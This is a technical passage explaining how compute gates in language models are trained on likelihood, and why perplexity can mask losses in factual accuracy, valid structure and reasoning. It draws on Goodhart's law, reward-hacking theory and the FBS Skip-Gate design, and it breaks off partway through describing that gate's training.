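# Compute gates trained on likelihood: how they can lose factual accuracy, valid structure and sound reasoning

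## Compute gates and how likelihood trains them

A compute gate is a component of a language model that controls whether a piece of computation is run, skipped, repeated or stopped. A model without gates does the same amount of computation for every word, whether it is the last word of a proverb or the result of a long division. Engineers usually train gates to save computation while maintaining likelihood, the probability the model assigns to text. Likelihood is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what users mostly want, such as true statements, code that runs or sound arguments. Proxy-signal misalignment is a gap between the signal used to train a gate and the quality users want, so that improving one can harm the other.

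### From tokens to perplexity

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next token and, after "Charles" is added to the text, gives "Darwin" a high probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, so its output becomes part of its input.

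Most large models are transformers, stacks of layers with a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each token travels up the stack as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's state separately. Each part adds a correction to the hidden state and leaves the rest in place. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, write this as

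h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + o(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the state entering layer part ℓ and o(ℓ) is the correction. If the correction is small, leaving it out changes little, and much of the case for skipping layers rests on that. After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose a model answers the Darwin question and gives 0.5 to "Charles", 0.8 to "Darwin" and 0.25 to the full stop. The likelihood of the three tokens is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. This product shrinks towards zero as texts grow, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability and is measured in nats. The three tokens have NLLs of 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats, which add up to 2.30 and average 0.77.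 Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice between slightly more than two tokens. Lower is better for both NLL and perplexity. The full stop contributes more than half of the NLL in this example, and the surname contributes less than a tenth.

*Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, warns against comparing the perplexities of models that tokenize text differently. This problem does not arise when a gated model is compared with the full-compute model, which is the same model with every layer or step executed, because both use the same token vocabulary.

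### What a gate can decide

Learned gates are older than large language models. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) used a small gating network to switch the units of a large hidden layer on or off for each input. They aimed to keep a tenth of the units on, and they made the gating network need much less computation than the layer it controlled, since otherwise it would have used up the computation it saved. Similarly, a typical gate in a language model passes a token's hidden state through one or two small matrices to produce a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a decision. The gating policy is the complete rule, including the threshold. Engineers can often move the threshold after training to trade quality for speed.

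In layer skipping, a token bypasses all or part of a layer and continues to the next. Mixture-of-Depths, a well-known example, caps the number of tokens that may enter a layer. Li and Harris (2026) point out in *SafeDepth* that skipping causes two problems. First, the next layer receives a state unlike its usual input. Second, the skipped token's keys and values, which attention uses to look up earlier text, are missing when later tokens need them. Li and Harris replace the missing layer with a small trained adapter and compute the keys and values anyway. Laitenberger and colleagues copy the hidden state and the keys and values to the layers above.

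Early exit stops the computation at an intermediate layer and predicts from there. *VALSE* (2026) formally distinguishes this from routing each token at each layer. An early-exit system always runs every layer from the first to some layer k, whereas a router makes on the order of L × N separate decisions for L layers and N tokens. Many early-exit systems have no trained gate and instead exit when confidence in the intermediate prediction passes a threshold.

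A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, and its gate determines when to stop. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attach a gate that gives a probability of stopping after each pass. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) traces variable depth to Adaptive Computation Time, a 2016 method for recurrent networks, and to PonderNet, which learns a distribution over stopping times.

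Other gates control more than a single layer. In test-time training, a model adjusts its own weights while in use, and a gate can control whether it updates them on the current text. A gate can also pass a query to a procedure that uses more compute, such as a bigger model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) surveys methods for choosing between whole models.

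### The usual objective

Li and Harris give a fairly standard recipe for the first phase of training their gate:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × KL divergence + λ₂ × computation.

Cross-entropy here is the average NLL of the true next token in the training texts, so lowering it raises the likelihood of those texts. The two λs are weights that the engineers choose.

The middle term uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the gated model has drifted from the full-compute model, which stays frozen and acts as a teacher. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the divergence from P to Q is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all tokens. If the full-compute model gives three candidate tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the gated model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.027 nats. Swapping the models gives 0.029, because the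 measure is not symmetric. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This term carries more information than cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the token that came next, but it also rewards the gated model for copying the teacher's mistakes.

The last term penalises computation, and designs differ most here. Li and Harris penalise the average probability of executing a layer. Lin, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?*, add up a token's gate values over all the gated layers and square the sum, which penalises heavy use by a single token disproportionately. Laitenberger and colleagues penalise large gate values and also lower the share of tokens that a layer may process from 100% to 80% during training. None of these penalties measures time. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* calls for claims about adaptive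 depth to include executed depth, operation counts, latency or throughput. That seems right, since skipping a layer saves no time if the hardware waits for it anyway.

### Training a yes-or-no decision

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work when a gate makes a hard decision about whether to run a layer. If the threshold is 0.5 and the gate's score rises from 0.61 to 0.62, the layer runs exactly as before. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the gate learns nothing.

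The common way round is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass uses the hard decision, while the backward pass, which computes the gradients, treats the threshold as if it had let the score through unchanged. Li and Harris write the gate as

gate = sg(z − p) + p,

where p is the probability of executing the layer, z is the hard decision (1 or 0), and sg, for stop-gradient, tells the algorithm to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. With p = 0.6 and z = 1, the forward value is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the layer runs in full. Going backward, only the last p counts, and the gradient flows as though p had weighted the layer's output. Training has to evaluate both the layer and its substitute to do this. The savings come only in use.

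The resulting gradient is an approximation. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but that the sign may be wrong after the gradient passes back through several layers. In their small test on handwritten digits, it still gave the lowest test error of the methods they compared. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports that an unbiased estimator beat it on some tasks.

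Bengio and colleagues also derive an unbiased estimator, a special case of an older algorithm called REINFORCE. It switches the gate on with probability p, then multiplies the resulting loss by the difference between the decision and p. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy on any one try. It needs only the final value of the loss, however it was computed, so it works even when the loss only records whether the answer was wrong. Some designs avoid both methods. Lin and colleagues multiply the chosen branch by the gate's score so that the gradient can reach the gate, and Laitenberger and colleagues use smooth gates that scale each layer's output during training.

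The derivation behind the unbiased estimator also shows what a gate learns. Let L₁ be the expected loss when the layer runs and L₀ the expected loss when the model skips it. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the gate's raw score is

p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀).

If each execution adds a penalty λ to the loss, the last bracket becomes L₁ − L₀ + λ. Gradient descent then pushes the gate towards running the layer when doing so lowers the original loss by more than λ, and towards skipping it otherwise. With a penalty of 0.02 nats, the gate learns to run a layer that lowers the loss by 0.03 nats and skip one that lowers it by 0.01. Straight-through training only approximates this rule, but it also judges a layer by its effect on the loss. When the loss is NLL, the only benefit of a layer that counts in training the gate is how much it lowers NLL. Zhu and colleagues use this rule explicitly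 in a second stage of training, where they teach their gate to continue when another loop lowers a token's NLL by more than a small margin.

### Why engineers choose likelihood

Likelihood needs no labels, because the next word of any text is already there to check the prediction against. The web therefore supplies almost unlimited training material. Likelihood is also a dense signal, meaning that it gives a number for every token. An outcome reward, which is computed from the finished answer, gives one number for the whole attempt. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a model answers a maths question with 21 and learns that the answer is wrong, but not which step caused the error. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a popular method that learns from differences in reward among several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no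 signal if every attempt fails.

Scoring a given text also takes less computation than writing an answer, because a transformer can score every token in a single pass but must run a new step for each token it writes. Training a gate may take millions of examples, so the difference in computation is large.

Likelihood partly reflects what a model knows. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model can predict only if it has learned something about the world, such as the square root of 4 or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A gate that destroyed all of the model's knowledge would raise its NLL, and training would correct it. But *Large Language Models* says that nothing in the training methods it has described enforces truth. Relying on likelihood is also risky because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target.

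### Three qualities and their tests

Factual accuracy is the extent to which a model's statements agree with the facts. Researchers usually measure it with questions that have known answers. MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, tests knowledge and reasoning together, while TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes the probability of each option and counts the most probable as the model's answer. In generative scoring, the model writes an answer and the evaluator checks it. Laitenberger and colleagues report the two separately. Log-likelihood scoring is close to the training signal of a gate trained on likelihood, so generative scoring is a more independent check.

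Structural validity is whether an output obeys a formal grammar or specification. It is the easiest of the three to check because a program can do it. For example, a parser will reject JSON, a common format for exchanging data, if a single bracket is missing. Tests of code commonly also check whether the program works. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ run the model's program against test cases and report pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt. A program can parse and still compute the wrong thing, so we can't tell from a low pass@1 alone whether structure or logic failed.

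Reasoning quality is whether the steps of an argument or calculation support its conclusion. Researchers usually measure it by the share of correct final answers on sets such as GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and the harder MATH-500. This share is only a proxy, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing or by making two errors that cancel. Grading each step measures reasoning quality more directly, but requires a grader that can judge steps.

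### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a gate and the data it is later used on. The simpler kind is a change of domain. A gate trained on web pages may be used on contracts, medical notes or a language that was rare in its training data. It learned which tokens are easy from web pages, and a token that could safely skip layers there may need every layer in a contract.

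The other kind arises even when the subject stays the same. Language models learn by teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true preceding text at each position rather than its own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) identified this as the main difference between training and use, because in use the preceding tokens are the model's own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model writes something odd, it must continue from text that may be unlike any in its training data.

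*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) bounds the total error a model accumulates on text it writes itself. Let ε be the average error per token on given text and T the number of tokens. The total error lies between Tε, if mistakes never cause further mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. For 500 tokens and an ε of 0.001, that is between 0.5 and 250. Perplexity reflects only ε, so it does not show where in this range a model falls. In the paper's experiment with a small GPT-2 model continuing Wikipedia passages, the accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

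How much this matters for today's models is less clear. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had questioned the effect, and *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), which found it sizeable in audio, cites evidence that text models may suffer little. GPT-2 is also very weak by today's standards, and a worst-case bound doesn't predict how large the effect will usually be. The effect can be measured, however. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) totals a student model's KL divergence from its teacher over reference texts and over texts the student wrote, then takes the difference. With the full-compute model as teacher, the same calculation would measure how far a gated model drifts in use.

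Gates are particularly exposed to this second shift. Lin and colleagues observe that each skip changes the hidden state on which later gates act. Teacher forcing covers this effect if the skips happen during training, but it doesn't cover errors that the gate's skipping causes in the generated text, which then becomes the input for every later decision. Training on text the model writes itself would cover those errors. Scheduled sampling mixes the model's own tokens into the training text, while in on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab describes, a teacher model scores each token of an answer the student model wrote. Both lose some of the computational savings that made likelihood attractive, because the model has to generate text before it can be scored.

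## How a likelihood target can hide lost accuracy

A gate trained on likelihood trades computation against NLL, while users want answers that use less computation and are still correct. The same skips often serve both aims, because skipping a layer that changes nothing saves computation without affecting the answer. The aims conflict when a small rise in average NLL comes with a large loss of correct answers.

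### Two objectives

For a gating policy g, let S(g) be the computation it saves per token compared with the full-compute model. Let D(g) be the resulting rise in average NLL per token, and E(g) the fall in the share of answers that are correct. Training maximises

S(g) − μD(g),

while the user would like to maximise

S(g) − κE(g).

Here μ and κ are exchange rates between computation and quality. The first line is the usual training loss, rearranged and without its KL term. In it, μ = 1/λ, where λ is the penalty per layer execution.

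Now compare two policies, where the second saves more computation by ΔS, raises NLL by a further ΔD and loses a further ΔE of the correct answers. Training favours the second policy and the user favours the first exactly when

μΔD < ΔS < κΔE.

The result therefore depends on whether ΔD can be small while ΔE is large. Suppose an answer has T tokens, but its correctness depends on only a few of them, each with a single right value. The chance of sampling them all correctly is exp(−L), where L is the sum of their NLLs. If the NLL of one of these tokens rises by δ, the chance of a correct answer is multiplied by exp(−δ), but the average NLL rises by only δ/T. Every token has the same weight in the average, whether it is a digit in a drug dose or the word "the", and that weight shrinks as answers get longer.

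### A wrong date and a broken file

Suppose a 100-token answer contains a two-token date. Under one policy, each date token has an NLL of 0.2 nats. A second policy moves computation away from the date. Each date token's NLL rises to 1.5 nats, while the NLL of each of the other 98 tokens falls by 0.0265 nats. The date adds 2.6 nats to the total and the other tokens subtract 2.597, so the average rises by only 0.00003 nats per token and perplexity barely changes. But the chance of sampling both date tokens correctly falls from exp(−0.4), or 67%, to exp(−3), or 5%. Training would favor the second policy if it saved even a little computation.

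In the other example, the gate raises the error rate on every token rather than trading some tokens against others. Suppose a model is writing a 500-token JSON file, and a single misplaced token makes the file invalid. The chance of such an error is 0.0001 per token with full compute and 0.002 with the gate. The gate raises the average NLL by about 0.0019 nats, and so perplexity by about 0.2%, but the share of valid files falls from 95% (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) to 37% (0.998⁵⁰⁰).

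The date example requires a gate that can't distinguish date tokens from their neighbours. Losing the date raises the loss by 1.3 nats per date token, which is 65 times a penalty of 0.02 nats, so a gate that could distinguish those tokens would run the layer for them. Otherwise, the gate learns from the average benefit over all the tokens it can't tell apart, and it learns to skip if fewer than one in 65 of them is a date token and the rest gain nothing from the layer. In the JSON example, if skipping one layer at each token causes the whole rise in loss, the rise per token is only a tenth of the penalty, so even a gate that predicted every token's benefit perfectly would skip. Small errors spread over a long output are therefore the harder problem for a likelihood target, because a more accurate gate doesn't solve it.

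Both calculations assume that the model samples from its predicted probabilities. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and can make the result better or worse. It would always choose a bracket with a probability of 0.998, so the JSON file would stay valid if the damage were spread evenly. But if the same total damage, about 0.95 nats, fell on one closing bracket, that bracket's probability would drop to about 0.39. If most of the remainder went to a single wrong token, greedy decoding would break the file every time. Similarly, it would choose a date token with a probability of 0.22 only if no other token had a higher probability.

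This compounding affects reasoning in general, not only gates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that correctness at each step becomes a less reliable guide to a correct solution as the chain of steps grows.

### The objection from proper scoring

Likelihood has a defence that most proxies lack. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's prediction, the expected NLL is

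H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H(P), the entropy of P, is uncertainty that no model can remove. The KL divergence is zero only when Q equals P, so a model can't gain by distorting its predictions. The same reasoning covers a gate. If the gated model makes exactly the predictions of the full-compute model on every text, it writes the same answers with the same probabilities, and it loses no accuracy, validity or reasoning.

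A gate that changes no prediction can only skip computation that had no effect. Once the loss includes a penalty for computation, training can favour skipping more, even if the predictions change somewhat. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 nats per execution and the gate skips ten executions per token, each of which raises NLL by just under the penalty. If the effects simply add up, a 200-token answer accumulates almost 2 nats. Training also steers the gate towards skipping executions on the tokens where this raises NLL least, which aren't necessarily the tokens where it loses the fewest correct answers. Although a proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best score, the better-scoring of two imperfect models can still be the less accurate one.

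How much damage could 2 nats do? Divergences add up along a text, so an average KL of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a divergence of 2 nats between the two models' distributions over whole answers. (The average must be over answers the full-compute model writes; training usually measures it on given texts.) The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, such as the answer being correct. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares with other bounds, limits this distance to

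√(1 − exp(−KL)),

which is 0.93 at 2 nats. The better-known Pinsker inequality gives √(KL/2), which is 1 at that point and so rules out nothing.

An upper bound only limits what is possible, but large losses of accuracy can occur within it. Suppose the full-compute model answers correctly 95% of the time, and the gated model differs from it only by shifting probability from correct answers to wrong ones. If accuracy falls to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or 1.99 nats. It is very unlikely that all of a gated model's divergence would reduce accuracy in this way. If the same KL divergence were spread over harmless choices of wording, the model would lose hardly any accuracy.

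The bounds are also reassuring for a gate that stays very close to its teacher. With a KL of 0.0001 per token, the 200-token answer accumulates 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which is the tighter of the two bounds below about 1.594 nats, then limits the drop in accuracy to ten percentage points. A KL term in the training loss therefore protects accuracy if it keeps the divergence that low on the answers users actually request.

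### Likelihood and factual error

The proper-scoring argument concerns the distribution of text, which is not the same as the truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's influential theory of hallucination, a fact is any statement that the distribution of documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

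Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, go further and show that likelihood training leads to errors even when every training text is true. They compare writing with a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier must tell valid statements from random errors. Any language model can act as this classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

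2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The second term compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors, and is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability they have in the training distribution.

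Likelihood training tends to make the calibration error δ small. If a model puts 30% of its probability on statements that make up 40% of the training text, training raises that probability because doing so lowers the NLL. But Kalai and colleagues note that δ is zero even for a model that gives every string the same probability and so has no knowledge of the language. A gate could therefore remove knowledge from a model while training kept the model calibrated.

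Their main example, birthdays, shows how little average NLL can rise when accuracy is lost. Suppose a gate skips the layers a model needs to recall birthdays it had learned well, and the model then spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days. Each birthday adds ln 365, or 5.9 nats, to the total NLL. If the texts contain one birthday in every 2,000 tokens, average NLL rises by 0.003 nats and perplexity by 0.3%, although the model now gets almost every birthday wrong. As with the date, a gate that could detect birthdays in advance would avoid this loss of accuracy.

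Many factual errors, however, aren't caused by the gate. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Running every layer wouldn't help, because the model never learned those facts properly. They also trace errors to false training texts, to prompts unlike the training data, and to tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". A gated model inherits all of these errors from the full-compute model, so a study that reports only the gated model's factual errors reveals little about the gate's effect.

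Of the causes of error described in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", the one a gate can directly worsen is a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the task or fits it badly. The paper gives the example of asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. The paper interprets this as R1 being a better model for the task, since the two probably had similar training data. R1 used extra computation to reach the correct answer, and a gate that withheld that computation would have lost the answer.

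### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a target.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. In a simple model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal variances, the expected G is half of M. This applies to every gate chosen for its low NLL, but on its own it is fairly harmless, since the gate with the better score is still the better choice on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to correct, because one can discount the score using Bayes' rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application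 to value alignment* (2024) adds that the effect stays weak with normally distributed noise, but if extreme noise is common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the highest scores. A gate that is harmless on most texts but does severe damage on a few would be closer to this second case.

Extremal Goodhart fits gates best. In this form of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes a system into states where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the relation was always too simple or because a different process takes over. Researchers learned how perplexity relates to accuracy largely from models that run all their layers. Skipping layers produces hidden states that those models never produce, and a higher penalty on computation moves the gated model further from the models they studied.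 Pruning, which permanently deletes layers, shows a similar pattern. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that models kept much of their performance on writing tasks after losing a few layers, but that deeper cuts disproportionately harmed reasoning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing what made it a good proxy. Across ordinary models, low perplexity and high accuracy both come from how much the model has learned. A gate that improves its NLL by allocating computation to phrasing changes the proxy without adding knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with learned reward models, in which informative answers tend to be long and selecting for the reward may produce longer answers that are no better. In the date example, the likelihood of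 98 tokens likewise improves slightly while the answer gets worse.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue its own goals. A gate made of one or two small matrices has no goals, so its failures are better understood as ordinary statistical effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial Goodhart even for the language models it studied, because they weren't powerful enough to carry out such strategies.

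### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call the pair hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one but never reverses the owner's order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A gate with a limited budget similarly has to select where to work, and the date example is the same kind of reversal.

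Their main theorem shows that if the probabilities in a policy can vary freely, even over a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This holds even when we consider only policies with a nearly perfect proxy score. By this standard, likelihood is almost certainly hackable as a proxy for correctness.

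The theorem doesn't apply perfectly to gates, though. It covers decision problems with finitely many states and rewards that add up step by step, while the correctness of an answer depends on the whole answer. It also assumes that the policy can vary independently in every state, but a small gate uses the same few parameters in all of them. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though it may not be likelihood. An engineer choosing among ten thresholds for a trained gate can therefore compare all 45 pairs and check whether likelihood and accuracy rank any pair differently. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, since training may never reach the bad policies.

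*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The obvious baseline for a gate is the full-compute model, which saves no computation and loses no accuracy. The user's objective is zero there, so a gate has failed in this sense only if κE(g) exceeds S(g). A gate that halves the computation but loses one point of accuracy may be what the user wanted.

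Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on imperfect rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and varied how hard they optimised. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for gates. They explain the fall by treating the possible policies in their setting as a many-sided solid, with each reward corresponding to a direction within it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. By analogy, a gate first skips computation that hardly matters, and starts giving up something valuable only when little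 of that computation is left to skip.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimization before further gains on the proxy can lower the true reward. The rule prevented that drop in every experiment, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For a gate, stopping early would reduce the compute savings, and finding the angle would still require measuring correctness.

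### Why perplexity and compute raise no alarm

Engineers would naturally monitor perplexity on held-out text and average computation per token. Training has already optimised both, so a gate with the faults described above will score well on them. Computation falls as intended, and the rise in perplexity may be too small to notice. Suppose the NLLs of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats. On a test of 100,000 independent tokens, the average then has a standard error of 0.0063 nats, more than three times the 0.0019-nat increase that ruined most of the JSON files. Comparing the gated and full-compute models token by token on the same text removes much of this noise, but an engineer who detected a 0.2% rise in perplexity would probably still ignore it.

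In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that an average can hide a mistake almost completely. They consider a transformer that copies strings of zeros and ones. Suppose it copies some very long string with complete confidence. If one bit of the input changes, the model's predictions barely move, because one bit is a tiny part of a long input, so it still writes the original string. The copy is now wrong, but only one token has a high NLL. That NLL is bounded, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows. Veličković and colleagues observed the same tendency, with more noise, in the language model Gemma 3 4B.

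They argue that averaging isn't the only problem, because perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. In their simplified model, a classifier is right with probability a and always has confidence c in its choice between two options, which gives an average NLL of

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A binary classifier that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence has an average log loss of 0.47 nats, while one that is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence has a loss of 0.42, a better score despite more mistakes. If skipping layers makes an overconfident model less confident, its perplexity can improve while its accuracy falls.

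Perplexity can still be useful. When Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and tested many checkpoints on similar strings, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation became positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares styles of written reasoning on Gemma-3 4B. In that comparison, plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while LongPPL, a variant that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant context, had only 0.60 to 0.62. Reweighting tokens therefore doesn't always help, although these reasoning chains were short and LongPPL was designed for long texts. The Skip-Gate narrows the target in another way, by rewarding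 the likelihood of the right option.

Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood can miss the damage too. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on MMLU. When they compared the likelihoods of the options, only removing the earliest layers reduced accuracy much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also reduced it sharply. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it on answers from the original. It kept nearly 90% of its performance on likelihood-scored tests but only 63.4% on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarisation. People removed the layers in these experiments, so the results don't show that a learned gate would make the same cuts.

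In another experiment, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and scored only the first token of the answer to simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy and the log-probability of the right token both dropped substantially when they removed certain middle layers, so the damage was visible in the likelihood of that token. In code, removing layer 23 of a Qwen model sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses. The simplest way to detect such errors is to run a parser on the model's output.

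*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage profile, which is the probability that a response drawn from a reference distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the ratio between these two likelihoods, whereas the coverage profile describes the ratio's whole distribution, including rare cases where the model makes a response far less likely. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage better predicted whether any of N attempts would succeed. However, the paper's main theorem is that training on likelihood implicitly improves coverage, and does so faster than it improves cross-entropy.

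Coverage normally can't be measured, because nobody knows the true distribution of text. Chen and colleagues point out that it can be measured when the reference is a teacher model whose probabilities are available. For a gated model, the full-compute model is such a teacher. Chen and colleagues also prove that the coverage profile is at most KL/ln(N/e). With a KL of 2 nats and an N of 100, up to 55% of the full-compute model's answers could have become at least a hundred times less likely under the gated model. The true share may be far smaller, and an engineer can estimate it by sampling answers from the full-compute model and scoring them with both models.

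## The Skip-Gate, rewarded for the likelihood of the right option

*FBS* (Wang, 2026) describes a compute gate trained on a narrower kind of likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The term "proxy-signal misalignment", as applied to gates, comes from this paper. In the limitations section, Wang calls the problem an inherent risk because the gating policy relies on likelihood-based proxies and has no direct supervision on factuality, valid structure or the quality of reasoning. Wang warns that under distribution shift this can lead to "trading off the wrong aspects of quality". The warning is one sentence long and cites no experiment, but several measurements elsewhere in the paper are relevant to it.

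Wang built FBS, the Fovea-Block-Skip Transformer, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. He modeled the design on fluent readers, who glimpse the words ahead, take in phrases as units and skim the easy parts. The Parafovea-Attention Window predicts up to 15 tokens ahead and condenses the predictions into a preview. The Chunk-Head groups tokens into phrases, and the Skip-Gate selects which layers each token skips.

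### How the gate decides

For every layer and every token the model writes, the gate receives a signal r from the token's current state and the preview z. A small neural network turns them into a skip probability,

p = σ(MLP([r; z])),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model skips the layer if p exceeds a threshold τ, so lowering τ produces more skipping. Wang tried thresholds of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. A gate that received only r was cautious and saved less computation, while one that received only the preview was faster but made more errors on hard questions.

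When the gate skips a whole layer for a token, the token's hidden state passes through unchanged and the layer stores no keys or values for it. Wang considers this safe because a skip never alters the entries of earlier tokens. But as the model generates more text, more of those earlier tokens also lack entries in layers they skipped, which could damage long outputs regardless of the signal used to train the gate.

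The gate mostly skips layers that barely change a token's hidden state. Wang measured how far each layer moved the hidden state and sorted the results into five equal groups. The skip rate was 62.1% in the group with the smallest movements and 17.8% in the group with the largest, and the association remained after Wang controlled for layer and position. But a small movement can still matter. One wrong bracket can break a program, and punctuation and structural separators are over-represented among the tokens that skip at least half their layers.

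### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Wang continued the model's pretraining on 12 billion tokens of Chinese and English text. The loss combined the usual cross-entropy with terms for the phrases and previews, plus a regulariser that kept the skip probabilities from becoming extreme. Every layer still ran, and Wang trained the gate with a straight-through estimator.

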